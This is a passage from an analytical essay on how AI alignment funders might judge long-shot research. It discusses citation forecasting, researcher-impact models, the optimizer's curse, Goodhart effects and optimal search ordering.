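| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 0.18 | 23.4% |
| Hermes 3 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 18.8% |
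| Random order | 0 | 0.05 | 5% |

To calculate average precision, you go down the model's ranking and stop at each paper that actually finished in the top 5%. At each stop, you work out what share of the papers so far were in the top 5%, then you average these shares. A perfect ranking scores 1.

The papers that MIRAI ranked in its top 5% had about seven times as many citations as the average paper, so the objection is wrong if it means that nobody can identify any of the tail in advance. Li and Jacobson's plot shows that the model also performs well above chance for the top 1%, but they give no single figure for its accuracy there. They don't test the top 0.1% or 0.01%, where a success would have to rank to justify odds of one in a hundred.

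It is also unclear how much of this is foresight about research. The model doesn't adjust for field, so it can improve its accuracy by predicting more citations for papers from large, fast-growing fields. When Li and Jacobson used it to pick the papers from 2025 and 2026 that would be most cited after five years, nearly all of its top 20 announced new AI models, including Qwen3, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Many researchers will use these models and cite the reports that describe them. But someone deciding whether to fund such a project would have had to predict whether the developers would build a good model, and the abstract is written only after they have done so.

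*How Do LLMs Encode Scientific Quality* (2026) supports this doubt. It examined a language model's internals to find which features of a paper were useful for predicting its citations. Two of the main groups of features were signs that the paper was a survey and mentions of particular technologies, often newly fashionable ones. Both make a paper easier to find. A third group, specialised academic language, was harder to interpret. A forecaster that relies on such features may predict citations well but still be a poor guide to which project would do most to make AI safe.

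### What these tests leave out

Long shots are probably harder to judge than the typical project in these tests. Zhang and Evans (2025), in *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, measured how surprising more than two million papers were, using language models trained before the papers appeared. The most surprising papers were over-represented among both the most celebrated and the most discounted work. Reviewers' scores for them also varied more, and editorial decisions took longer. Surprise therefore helps to identify papers with a wide range of possible outcomes, for which good judgment would be most valuable, but it doesn't tell us which of them will succeed.

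Zhang and Evans also found that surprising papers received fewer citations in the short term, which matches the late recognition of highly novel papers. Forecasters who learn from two years of citations may therefore learn to undervalue unusual work.

Most of these tests involve picking the better of two ideas or ranking a list of papers. But a funder comparing a long shot with an incremental project needs to know roughly how likely the long shot is to succeed, since a 5% chance justifies five times as much spending as a 1% chance. A forecaster could rank every proposal correctly and still overestimate all the probabilities tenfold.

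Small probabilities are hard to check, even with a long record. Suppose a funder estimates that each of 50 independent projects has a 5% chance of success. If the estimates are right, there is still an 8% chance that all 50 fail. If each project's true chance is only 1%, there is a 39% chance that at least one succeeds, which the funder might take as proof of good judgment. Few alignment funders have backed 50 comparable projects, and many of those they have backed may take years to succeed or fail.

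None of these tests asked anyone to forecast which alignment agenda would matter. Wen and colleagues tested researchers on five topics, including alignment, but alignment accounted for at most 12 of the 45 pairs, and those pairs compared specific methods on benchmarks. Predicting which of two training methods will score higher is very different from predicting whether a theory of how AI systems deceive people will ever be useful. The benchmark result is available within weeks, but nobody has agreed on what would count as success for the theory, so a forecast recorded today might be impossible to score.

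The existing evidence may therefore strengthen the case for incremental projects, which are most like the projects in the tests, with familiar methods and quick results. If AI forecasters can help a funder discard the weaker half of its incremental proposals but can't do the same for its long shots, a long shot would have to beat the remaining incremental projects, which are better than the average for their class.

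A funder that thinks it can pick long shots could start by asking reviewers for separate, written probabilities that a project will reach particular milestones within a year or two. Projects are more likely to reach such milestones than to succeed in the end, and they reach them sooner, so the funder would need far fewer projects to check whether the probabilities were about right. This still wouldn't show whether the reviewers can tell which milestones matter, because researchers can prove every theorem they promised without affecting how anyone builds AI.

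## Choosing people instead of projects

Even if nobody can recognise an outstanding project in advance, a funder may be able to recognise an outstanding researcher. The funder could then support the best people and let them choose their own projects. The main evidence for this reply comes from studies that follow scientists through their careers to see whether the same people keep writing important papers.

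### A stable factor multiplied by a random draw

In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), Sinatra, Wang and colleagues studied 2,887 physicists who had each published for at least 20 years. They measured a paper's impact by its citations after ten years. They first tried a model in which every paper's impact is a random draw from the same distribution, so physicists differ only in how many papers they write. The model didn't correctly predict how the impact of a physicist's most-cited paper depends on how many papers they had written or how well cited their other papers were.

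Their alternative, the Q-model, adds one number for each scientist. Each project has a potential p, drawn at random from a distribution that is the same for everyone. The scientist then multiplies this potential by a factor Q, which stays the same throughout their career:

impact = Q × p.

To estimate Q, you average the logarithms of the citations to a scientist's papers, subtract the average logarithm of p, and raise e to the result. Three physicists with about 100 papers each had Qs of 9.99, 3.31 and 1.49. On projects with equal potential, the first would get nearly seven times as many citations as the third.

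The variance was 0.93 for the logarithm of p and 0.21 for the logarithm of Q, so Q accounts for only 18% of the variance in the log impact of a single paper. But a modest advantage on each paper greatly increases the chance of a very high-impact one. In this model, a physicist whose Q is two standard deviations above average has a 5% chance of getting a given paper into the top 1%, compared with 0.5% for a physicist with an average Q. The chances of reaching the top 0.01% are about 1 in 1,300 and 1 in 53,000, respectively, if p is still lognormal that far out.

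Q seems to matter more in other groups. In *Success and luck in creative careers*, Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra (2019) fitted the same model to 1.2 million scientists in 14 fields. The random draw accounted for 52% to 56% of the variance, with theoretical computer science at the low end. Restricted range may explain part of the difference, since physicists who publish for 20 years are probably more alike than scientists in general.

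### When the best work comes

A scientist's most-cited paper is equally likely to be any of the papers they publish, from the first to the last. Sinatra and colleagues call this the random-impact rule. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for the first paper he published, and John Fenn won one for work he published after Yale had forced him to retire. Most physicists in the sample published their most-cited paper within 20 years of their first, but changes in how many papers they wrote each year fully explain this. When the team shuffled the citations among each physicist's papers, the overall timing of the most-cited papers stayed the same. The rule also held in six other disciplines, including biology and economics.

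The order isn't completely random, however. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2017) examined the careers of 20,040 scientists, 3,480 artists and 6,233 film directors. A person's best work could come at any point, but their second-best tended to be close to it. A scientist's two most-cited papers were 1.57 times as likely to be consecutive as chance would predict. In a career of 50 papers, that raises the probability from 4% to about 6%.

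Liu and co-authors reproduced this pattern by assuming that people perform at a higher level for a while and then return to normal. By this measure, 90% of scientists had at least one hot streak, and about two thirds of those had only one. Streaks started at random points and typically lasted four or five years, and scientists didn't write more papers during them.

*Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers* (2021) found that a hot streak tends to begin when someone explores widely and then concentrates on one thing. Neither exploring nor concentrating alone was as closely linked to streaks. This might be useful advice, but people may also concentrate on a topic because it is already going well.

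### Choosing a project and choosing a person

Q doesn't help a researcher choose between two projects of their own. Suppose it doubles the value of both an incremental project with an 80% chance of success and a long shot with a 10% chance. To break even, the long shot must still be eight times as valuable as the incremental project if it succeeds. That ratio would change only if the researcher were better at one kind of work than the other.

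The random-impact rule is more encouraging, because an established researcher's best work may still be ahead of them. But this depends on finishing more projects, and a long shot that takes as long as five ordinary papers takes the place of five chances at a high-impact paper. The rule also doesn't show that project choice is unimportant. In the Q-model, p covers everything that varies between one scientist's papers, including both deliberate choices and luck. Someone who consistently chose better projects would have a higher Q.

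A funder choosing whom to support would like to know each person's Q, but can only estimate it from past work. The variances tell us how well the average log impact of a scientist's earlier papers should predict the log impact of the next one. This correlation is the funder's foresight, assuming the model is right:

| Earlier papers | Long-career physicists | Theoretical computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
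| 1 | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| Unlimited | 0.43 | 0.69 |

The impact of three of a physicist's papers predicts the impact of the next about as well as conference and grant reviewers do, by the higher estimates of reviewers' accuracy. A funder who supports someone for many projects can predict their average impact much better, because luck averages out across projects. Someone who knew a physicist's Q could predict the average log impact of their next 20 papers with a correlation of 0.9. But a researcher who takes on a long shot may complete only one project in the time it would take to write 20 papers, and the funder would then lose most of this advantage.

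Q also undervalues people who specialise in long shots, because it is based on average logarithms, which a single success hardly affects. A scientist with nine papers cited twice each and one cited 2,000 times would have a lower Q than a scientist with ten papers cited 10 times each, despite having 20 times as many citations in total. Among film directors, Janosov and colleagues gave Christopher Nolan a Q of 1,719 and Michael Curtiz, who directed *Casablanca*, a Q of 4.8, so ranking directors by Q would be a poor method for a funder who wants another *Casablanca*.

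Hot streaks are a reason to give somewhat more weight to recent work, but a streak that lasts four or five years may be over before it shows up in citations.

### How much people differ in advance

In *How much does performance differ between people?*, Daniel and Todd distinguish ex ante from ex post differences in people's performance. A lottery has huge ex post differences between players but no ex ante ones. Ex post, the top 1% of companies funded by the start-up accelerator Y Combinator account for more than 80% of their total market value. The top 1% of applicants for jobs such as cook would produce only 3.7% of the output.

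Science is one of the few fields in which Daniel and Todd found direct evidence of heavy-tailed ex ante differences between people, but the differences are fairly small. Using the Q-model's estimates for physicists, they calculate that the top 1% by career citations receive 7.2% of all citations. The model separates a paper's citations into Q, a factor that stays constant for each scientist, and p, a random factor that varies by paper. The top 1% of physicists hold only 3.1% of the total for Q, compared with 8.7% of the total for p held by the top 1% of random draws. The figure for Q is almost the same as the share of output from the top 1% of applicants for jobs such as mail carrier. Daniel and Todd attribute the large differences in career citations mainly to Q, but the number of papers people write seems to matter more, since its logarithm has a variance of 0.33, compared with 0.21 for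 the logarithm of Q.

These figures don't support some of the advice people draw from them. *How much do people differ in productivity?*, Todd's summary for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, suggests that changing career path to move from the 80th percentile to the 90th or 95th could multiply someone's expected output several times. Among the physicists, though, moving from the 80th percentile to the 90th raises career citations by about half and Q by about a fifth. The full review made Daniel and Todd slightly less confident that very large ex ante differences are widespread, but they still think it is often reasonable to assume expert performance is heavy-tailed.

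A commenter on Daniel and Todd's post doubted that even a large, predictable lead in citations would justify paying far more for the best scientist. The next-best person's work is probably not much worse, and the best person may end up using it anyway.

### What the stable factor measures

A scientist's Q could be stable for reasons other than ability. Sinatra and colleagues estimated Q separately from the first and second halves of the careers of 823 physicists with at least 50 papers. For 95% of them, the two estimates differed by no more than chance would explain. But someone who spends an entire career at a well-funded university, or in a field where papers cite each other heavily, could also have a stable, high Q. The team acknowledges that it doesn't know how Q depends on education, institution or field, and that the mathematics would be the same if Q reflected these factors instead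 of ability.

Early luck is another possible explanation. Simkin simulated 1,000 equally talented scientists who each wrote 25 papers, using a model in which citations are copied. In over half of the simulations, at least one scientist had three or more of the 25 most-cited papers. If each paper's citation count were an independent random draw, that would happen about 0.2% of the time. Simkin also found an error in how Sinatra's team had calculated one prediction of the model they rejected. Correcting it made that model fit much better, though the Q-model still fitted best.

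However, the physicists' papers were no better cited after their biggest hit than before it, so a single success doesn't seem to have brought their later work more citations. The sample can't rule out subtler effects of early luck, because it leaves out everyone who had a bad start and quit.

*Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) tries to determine whether success persists because of lasting differences between programmers or because one success temporarily helps the next. It studies programmers who publish reusable packages of code, and measures impact by how many other packages came to depend on each programmer's work. If lasting differences are the reason, two works far apart in a career should be as strongly correlated in impact as two neighbouring ones, but if one success temporarily helps the next, the correlation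 should fade with distance.

Ibrahim and Zaki therefore fitted the correlation between works k positions apart with A + B × d^k, where d is less than 1. The second term fades as k grows, leaving A. A was 0.25, so lasting differences explained about a quarter of the variance in impact. Their share of the persistence, A/(A + B), was only about a fifth, and momentum accounted for the rest. But that share rose to 35% in one half of the data and 100% in the other when Ibrahim and Zaki left out measurements that relied on filling a gap in the records. They interpret the lasting part as a mixture of skill, visibility and position on the platform.

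Discipline and period matter too. *Top performers and top journals* (2026), which covers 144,314 scientists, found that individual differences were secondary after accounting for both. But it had fewer than two observations per scientist on average, so it provides little evidence about how consistent people are over a whole career.

The strongest evidence that ability matters comes from tests people take before they have a reputation. Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang (2024) found that medallists at the International Science Olympiads, competitions for high-school students, were ten times as likely to win a major science prize as undergraduates from the world's top ten universities. Daniel and Todd review earlier work on the mathematics Olympiad, in which each extra point was associated with 4.5% more citations to the contestant's later research. The relationship was nearly as strong among people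 who had competed in the same year and taken their PhDs at the same university, so institutions can't explain most of the relationship.

Even so, a funder that supported only medallists would miss 95% of major science prizewinners. Gullich, Barth and colleagues (2025) found that exceptional young performers and exceptional adults are mostly different people in fields such as sport, music and science.

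The source of Q matters a great deal to a funder who wants to make AI safer, though it may not matter to one who only wants to predict citations. If Q reflects ability, supporting a high-Q researcher leads to better work. If it reflects a good laboratory, a less famous researcher in the same laboratory might do as well, and the high-Q researcher might do worse after leaving. If it reflects reputation, the funder may get more citations without getting better research.

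### Skill and luck in AI safety

Richard Ngo once compared people who recognised the dangers of AI early to investors with a single good insight. At some level, he believed they had been lucky to be so much more right than academics about AI progress. He now believes that people can be skilled enough to keep succeeding, and that the best thinkers in AI safety are still disproportionately those who arrived very early. He has therefore lost interest in recruiting many people in the hope that some turn out well, and instead tries to reach the very best.

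One commenter replied that social contagion, the spread of ideas among friends and colleagues, could explain who joined the field early. About a dozen people who attended the commenter's college between 2017 and 2020 now work full-time on AI safety, far more than from other colleges at the same university. They probably didn't all reach the same conclusion independently. But contagion explains who joined the field better than it explains who founded it, and the commenter thought it might have mattered less before 2017. People who join because of a friend can also turn out to be very good at the work.

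Ngo himself suggests that the founders of a set of ideas may seem brilliant because they use them better than anyone else. This is a serious problem for his view, because much of his evidence is that his most insightful conversations are with people who were there from the beginning. Success on an unrelated question would be better evidence. Another commenter observed that people who took AI risk seriously also tended to take COVID seriously in February 2020, but added that general pessimism could explain both.

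Alignment research has few completed successes to judge people by. RLHF is one of the most widely used results, and people still disagree about whether it did more good than harm. Short records are unreliable even when success is easy to measure. When Ibrahim and Zaki split each programmer's works into two random halves, the correlation between the halves was 0.53 for programmers with at least ten works but only 0.29 for those with at least three.

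Long shots make the problem worse. Suppose a researcher who is good at choosing them succeeds 5% of the time, and one who is bad at it succeeds 1% of the time. After five attempts, 77% of the good choosers and 95% of the bad ones will have no successes, so five failures are only weak evidence that a researcher chooses badly. A single success is much stronger evidence, because 23% of the good choosers will have at least one, compared with 5% of the bad ones. But a funder that waits for a success before supporting anyone will turn away more than three quarters of the good choosers.

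## Discounting the estimate for error

A funder choosing between projects or people compares estimates of how much good each would do. The highest estimate is usually too high, even if the estimators are as likely to overestimate as to underestimate. The funder therefore needs to know how much to discount it.

### The optimizer's curse

In an example from *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006), three options are all truly worth 0. Each estimate is the true value plus an error drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Any single estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so someone who picks that option and believes its estimate will be disappointed by that much on average. This happens because an option is more likely to come top if its error was favourable. With 30 options, the average disappointment is about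 2, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

Disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives figures for three options with evenly spaced true values. If neighbouring options are one standard deviation of error apart, the option with the highest estimate is the best one 73% of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.54. (The original paper gave 0.22 because of a faulty simulation.) At three standard deviations apart, those figures are 98% and 0.07.

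The curse is worse when some estimates are less reliable than others, as they usually are when a funder compares long shots with incremental projects. The blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), simulated a donor choosing between 15 "grounded" and 15 "speculative" charities. The true values of both kinds had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars, but the errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of 50 for the grounded charities and 200 for the speculative ones. The highest estimate belonged to a speculative charity 93% of the time. Yet a donor who chose the grounded charity with the highest estimate saved nearly twice as many lives on average as one who chose the highest estimate overall.

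Smith and Winkler's remedy is to take a weighted average of the estimate and what you would have expected before seeing it. If both the true values and the errors follow bell curves, the weight on the estimate is

1 / (1 + (standard deviation of errors / standard deviation of true values)²).

This comes to 0.8 for the grounded charities and 0.2 for the speculative ones. Since the donor expects any charity to be worth 0 before seeing an estimate, a speculative charity needs an estimate four times as high as a grounded charity's to rank equally. With this correction, the donor chose correctly between the top charity of each kind about 75% of the time, up from 30%.

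Advocates of long shots can fairly object that the two kinds of charity in the example had equally spread-out true values. If the standard deviation of the speculative charities' true values were 150 instead of 100, the best-looking speculative charity would be about as good on average as the best-looking grounded one. Long shots can therefore compete despite larger errors if their true values vary enough to make up for them. Errors that affect every estimate equally don't change which project looks best. For example, someone who overestimates the risk of an AI catastrophe by half may overestimate the value of every alignment project by half, which leaves their order unchanged.

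### What foresight is worth

If impact is lognormal, the same correction applies to its logarithm. Suppose a project's forecast is z standard deviations above the average forecast, and forecasts have a correlation of rho with the logarithm of impact. If the two are jointly normal, then among projects with this forecast the logarithm has a mean of mu + rho × sigma × z and a variance of sigma² × (1 − rho²), where mu and sigma are its mean and standard deviation among all projects.

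The average of a lognormal is e raised to the mean of the logarithm plus half its variance. The expected impact of this project is therefore exp(mu + rho × sigma × z + sigma² × (1 − rho²)/2), and the average impact of all projects is exp(mu + sigma²/2). Dividing the first by the second gives

expected impact / average impact = exp(rho × sigma × z − rho² × sigma²/2).

The table applies this to a project whose forecast is at the 99th percentile, where z is 2.33. The left-hand column shows a much more equal field for comparison. The middle column uses the sigma of 1.14 that Traag reports for citations within a field and year, and the right-hand column uses the top of the range assumed earlier for alignment. The correlations of 0.05 and 0.22 are for NeurIPS reviewers among accepted and rejected papers respectively, and 0.62 is the correlation Li and Jacobson found for their model's citation forecasts.

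| Foresight (rho) | Sigma 0.5 | Sigma 1.14 | Sigma 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 0.22 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 0.62 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 9.4 |
| 1 | 2.8 | 7.4 | 15 |

A heavy tail makes good foresight much more valuable but adds little when foresight is poor. A top forecast is nearly five times as valuable in the right-hand column as in the left-hand one when rho is 0.62, but only about 20% more valuable when rho is 0.05. Someone who backs a long shot because impact is heavy-tailed is therefore betting mostly on their own foresight. With a sigma of 1.14, a project that costs three times the average and has a forecast at the 99th percentile is a good buy if rho is 0.62 and a bad one if rho is 0.22.

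If impact is proportional to spending, a funder with a sigma of 1.14 could also spend up to 57% of its budget on improving its foresight, from a rho of 0.22 to 0.62, and still increase its total impact. However, the 0.62 comes from predicting citations to finished papers, and nobody has shown that a funder could buy such foresight about alignment proposals for any amount of money.

These figures are for a project exactly at the 99th percentile. The average for all projects in the top 1% by forecast is somewhat higher, ranging from 1.2 times the overall average when rho is 0.05 to 12 times when rho is 1. The 0.62 is a rank correlation, but converting it to the kind of correlation the formula uses would raise it only to about 0.64.

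The most important assumption is that the correlation, which researchers estimate mainly from ordinary projects, also holds in the tail. If forecasts cannot rank projects within the top tenth, then with a sigma of 1.14 and a rho of 0.62, a project at the 99th percentile would be worth the average for that tenth, which is 2.8 times the overall average rather than 4.0 times. The NeurIPS experiment suggests that forecasts do fail in this way, although the first analysis of NIH grants found the opposite.

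The formula also assumes that every project has some positive impact, but many long shots achieve nothing and some do harm. It also assumes that forecasting errors follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, which makes errors of several orders of magnitude extremely rare.

### When errors have heavier tails than true values

If very large errors are more common than very large successes, a project with a higher estimate can have a lower expected value. Suppose a typical project is worth 1 unit, one project in 1,000 is really worth 100, and one in a million is really worth 1,000. Suppose also that mistakes make one typical project in 100 look worth 100, and one in 1,000 look worth 1,000. A project with an estimate of 100 then has a 1 in 11 chance of being as good as it looks, so its expected value is 10. A project with an estimate of 1,000 has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance, so its expected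 value is about 2.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version of this result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. They studied the models that score answers in RLHF, but the mathematics applies to anyone who selects options by an imperfect estimate. In their proof, an estimate is the sum of a true value and an independent error, and the selector accepts only options with estimates above some threshold. If the errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than the true values, then as the threshold rises, the average true value of the accepted options falls back to the average of all the options, so very strong selection is no better than picking at random.

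For two power laws, "sufficiently heavier" means that the tail exponent of the true values exceeds that of the errors by more than 1. The margin has to be this large because genuine successes partly make up for their rarity by being worth more. If the errors instead have a thin enough tail, such as that of a bell curve, and true values have no upper limit, the average true value of the accepted options grows without limit as the threshold rises.

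Large errors can dominate even when each error follows a bell curve, if nobody knows how large the errors tend to be. In Eric Neyman's *How much do you believe your results?* (2023), the quality of health programmes follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Errors have a standard deviation of 1 in half of the trials and 3 in the other half, but the reader can't tell which kind of trial produced a result. A result of 2.5 implies an expected quality of 0.64, but a result of 4.5 implies only 0.52, because it almost certainly came from one of the noisier trials. Neyman then assumes a lognormal distribution for the size of the errors. Expected quality now peaks at a result of 2.8, which implies that the programme is at about the 72nd percentile.

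One commenter objected that the best programmes are many times better than the average one, so a bell-curve error would hardly affect their estimates. This is correct if the errors follow a bell curve of known width, as they might in a large, well-run trial. Neyman replied that we rarely know the width in messier settings. A very large estimate can also result from a mistake. In *Too Much Good News is Bad News*, Cunningham (2024) gives the example of an online experiment with a margin of error of one percentage point. An effect of 2% is persuasive, but an effect of 50% probably means someone set up the experiment incorrectly.

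Estimates of alignment work are probably closer to Neyman's messy case than to a large trial. They often multiply several guesses, and one slip can change the answer tenfold, as a misplaced decimal point apparently did in Sempere's estimate for the Oxford group. The ceiling on risk reduction limits the true values but not the errors, so even if the total risk is 20%, a chain of guesses can easily produce a reduction of 30 percentage points. The estimator would notice a figure of 30 and correct it, but might accept a figure of 10 produced by the same kind of mistake. An unusually high estimate is therefore a reason to check the calculation before funding the project.

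If errors are independent of true values, selecting by estimate is never worse on average than picking at random, but it can be worse if the two are related. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law weak when pushing a measure too far is useless and strong when it is harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives an example of the strong form, where the largest errors tend to occur where the true value is lowest, so harder selection drives the true value towards zero. Something similar could happen with research proposals if vague ones are both easier to overrate and less likely to work.

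### Averages from a few past projects

To discount an estimate, a funder needs to know the mean value of projects of that kind. It can estimate this from its own past projects, but a small number of them is a poor guide if impact is heavy-tailed. With a sigma of 2.2, half of all impact comes from the top 1.4% of projects. A random sample of ten has an 87% chance of including none of these, in which case the sample mean is typically about half the true mean. In the other 13% of samples, the sample mean averages more than four times the true mean.

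Larger samples help slowly. If impact is lognormal, the standard error of the average of n projects, as a fraction of the true average, is

√((exp(sigma²) − 1) / n).

To bring this down to 10%, a funder would need about 270 projects if sigma is 1.14 and about 12,500 if it is 2.2. If impact followed a power law with an alpha of 2 or less, its variance would be infinite and the formula wouldn't apply.

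Fitting a lognormal to the sample doesn't solve the problem, because the average depends heavily on sigma. With ten projects and a true sigma of 2.2, the estimate of sigma has a standard error of about 0.5. Estimates within one standard error of the true sigma imply averages from 4 to 40 times the median.

A short record of long shots will therefore usually understate their value, unless it includes a huge success, in which case it probably overstates it. By the catastrophe principle, an extraordinary average over several projects is probably due to just one of them, so the funder should ask whether another success like it is likely.

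### Karnofsky's objection to literal estimates

In *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), published by the charity evaluator GiveWell, co-founder Holden Karnofsky objected to multiplying rough guesses together and treating the result as a project's expected value simply because it is as likely to be too low as too high. This gives no credit for better evidence, so it would favour a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars over one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. The website BeerAdvocate avoids this mistake by adding ten imaginary reviews to every beer, each with the site's average score of 3.66. The same rule would give the first restaurant 3.97 stars and the second 4.70.

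Suppose the values of possible actions follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone estimates that an action is worth X, but the estimate is so rough that its error also has a standard deviation of X. Smith and Winkler's correction gives the action an expected value of X/(X² + 1). That is 0.5 if X is 1, about 0.1 if X is 10 and about 0.01 if X is 100, so the expected value falls as the claim becomes more extravagant. Karnofsky used this example to answer people who had told him that the best charities must be those reducing the risk of human extinction, because the stakes were high enough to justify any imaginable probability of success.

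The example depends on assuming that true values follow a bell curve, which makes a true value of 10 about 10²² times less likely than a true value of 0. That contradicts the premise that impact is very unequal. If true values have a heavy tail, an action worth 10 or 100 is far more plausible. But Karnofsky's point about rough estimates still holds. An estimate of X with an error just as large raises the odds that the action is worth X rather than 0 by a factor of only 1.65, whatever the distribution of true values. If a long shot with such an estimate is still worth funding, it is almost entirely because of what the funder already believed about such projects.

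The choice of starting point therefore matters, and Karnofsky admitted that it is hard to justify. A donor could compare a deworming charity with other deworming charities, with health charities or with all charities. A funder could compare a new theory of deceptive AI with all alignment research or only with earlier attempts at ambitious theory, and these groups could have very different averages. Karnofsky therefore thought that people should usually make the adjustment by judgment rather than by formula. He later wrote Open Philanthropy's essay on hits-based giving, which is compatible with this view because it supports risky grants without asking funders to rank them by explicit estimates.

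Discounted estimates can still rank options. If every estimate is equally reliable and has the same starting point, discounting lowers the high estimates but doesn't change the order. If reliability differs, the order can change. For example, suppose the starting point is 0, an incremental project has an estimate of 2 with a weight of 0.8, and a long shot has an estimate of 6 with a weight of 0.2. The incremental project ranks higher, at 1.6 to 1.2. If the long shot's estimate were 10, it would rank higher, at 2.0 to 1.6. A funder that refused to make the comparison would still have to choose between them, but without knowing how large the long shot's payoff needed to be.

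GiveWell still uses explicit estimates. In *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, it keeps its "best guess" models, treats better inputs as the first defence against the optimizer's curse, and plans to spend more time on evidence from outside the models. According to titotal, GiveWell already multiplies the measured benefit of deworming by 0.13, because nearly all the evidence for that benefit comes from follow-ups to a single experiment.

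If a forecaster has already lowered an estimate to correct for a weakness, discounting it again for the same weakness counts that weakness twice. This could easily happen with long shots. An experienced researcher who gives a project a 5% chance of success may have started with a higher figure and lowered it because similar projects usually fail. A funder should therefore ask how the forecaster arrived at the number before applying a discount of its own.

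## Deciding how many long shots to try, and in what order

A funder can support several projects at once, and a researcher whose project fails can often start another. A long shot that would be a poor choice as someone's only project may therefore be a good choice as one of several.

### What more attempts are worth

If nobody can foresee which projects will have exceptional impact, the obvious way to get one is to try many. But this is not a reason to prefer projects that will probably fail. If the impact of incremental projects follows the same distribution as that of long shots, ten incremental projects are just as likely as ten long shots to include an outstanding result.

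The value of extra attempts depends on whether their results add up or people use only the best one. If the results add up, ten projects have ten times the expected value of one, however heavy the tail. If people use only the best result, as they might with ten methods for solving the same problem, the value is the largest of ten draws. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, works out how the largest draw grows with the number of draws, n. For a Pareto distribution, it grows as n^(1/alpha), which is the square root of n when alpha is 2. For a lognormal, it eventually grows more slowly, roughly as e raised to a multiple of the square root of ln n.

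The table gives the expected best result as a multiple of the average project's impact. The bell curve, included for comparison, has a standard deviation equal to one third of its mean.

| Attempts | Bell curve | Lognormal, sigma 1.14 | Pareto, alpha 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 10 | 8.9 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 23 | 28 |

The lognormal starts ahead because its top tenth holds more of the total, and the Pareto overtakes it only after several hundred attempts. Going from ten attempts to 100 roughly triples the best result with either distribution, but hardly improves it with the bell curve. In all three cases, after n independent attempts, the next one has a 1/(n + 1) chance of being the best so far. A heavy tail only makes a new record more likely to be much better than the old one.

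This argument supports cheap projects as much as risky ones. Suppose a budget would pay for either 100 incremental projects or 20 long shots that each cost five times as much. If impact follows a Pareto distribution with an alpha of 2, the best of 100 projects has an expected impact 8.9 times the average, and the best of 20 has 4.0 times. The long shots would need an average impact 2.2 times that of the incremental projects for their best result to be as good. If total impact mattered instead of the best result, they would need five times.

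Jones also doubts that new ideas come from a Pareto distribution. If they did, a constant flow of record-breaking ideas would be enough for steady economic growth, but the number of breakthrough US patents granted each year rose more than 20-fold over the twentieth century. Jones thinks it is more likely that researchers draw ideas from a thin-tailed distribution at an explosively growing rate. Patents are an imperfect measure, and the evidence covers the whole economy. But if alignment ideas also come from a thin-tailed distribution, a few dozen more attempts would improve the best result only slightly.

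### Weitzman's search rule

Suppose a long shot has a 10% chance of yielding 100 units of value and otherwise yields nothing, while an incremental project is certain to yield 15. Each costs 2. If you can try only one, the incremental project has the higher expected net value, 13 compared with 8.

Now suppose you can try both, one after the other, and keep the better result. If you start with the long shot, you pay 2 and have a 10% chance of getting 100 and stopping. Otherwise you pay another 2 for the incremental project and get 15. The expected value is

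−2 + 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × (15 − 2) = 19.7.

If you start with the incremental project, it is still worth trying the long shot afterwards, so you always pay for both:

−2 − 2 + 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 15 = 19.5.

The project that is worse on its own should therefore come first. Martin Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) gives a general rule for such problems. In his example, an organisation can develop either of two technologies for making the same product. It should start with the one that costs more and takes longer to develop, even though that one also has a lower expected payoff, a lower minimum payoff and more variance.

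His rule gives each project a reservation value. Imagine you already have a result worth z. Another project can help you only if it yields more than z, and its reservation value is the z at which the expected improvement exactly equals its cost. For the long shot,

2 = 0.1 × (100 − z), so z = 80.

For the incremental project,

2 = 15 − z, so z = 13.

You try the project with the highest reservation value first, and stop once your best result exceeds the reservation value of everything you haven't tried. When a project either succeeds or yields nothing, its reservation value is also its net expected value divided by its chance of success. That gives 8/0.1 = 80 and 13/1 = 13 again. The 80 is also what you would gain on average, after expenses, if you kept trying independent long shots like this one until one succeeded, because you would need ten attempts on average and so spend 20 to win 100.

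A project's reservation value doesn't depend on how badly the project might fail, because you can always fall back on something else. The only reason to try it now is that it might succeed well enough to end the search. Weitzman concludes that "low-probability high-payoff situations should be prime candidates for early investigation".

The gain from choosing the right order is tiny, so this result supports long shots less strongly than it seems to. Starting with the long shot saves the 2 units you would have spent on the incremental project, but only in the 10% of cases where the long shot succeeds, for an expected gain of 0.2. Most of the benefit comes from trying both projects instead of one, which raises the expected value from 13 to at least 19.5.

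The rule also depends on the 10% chance being correct. If the true chance is 1%, both orders yield just under 12, so you would do better to try only the incremental project.

### How a short deadline changes the order

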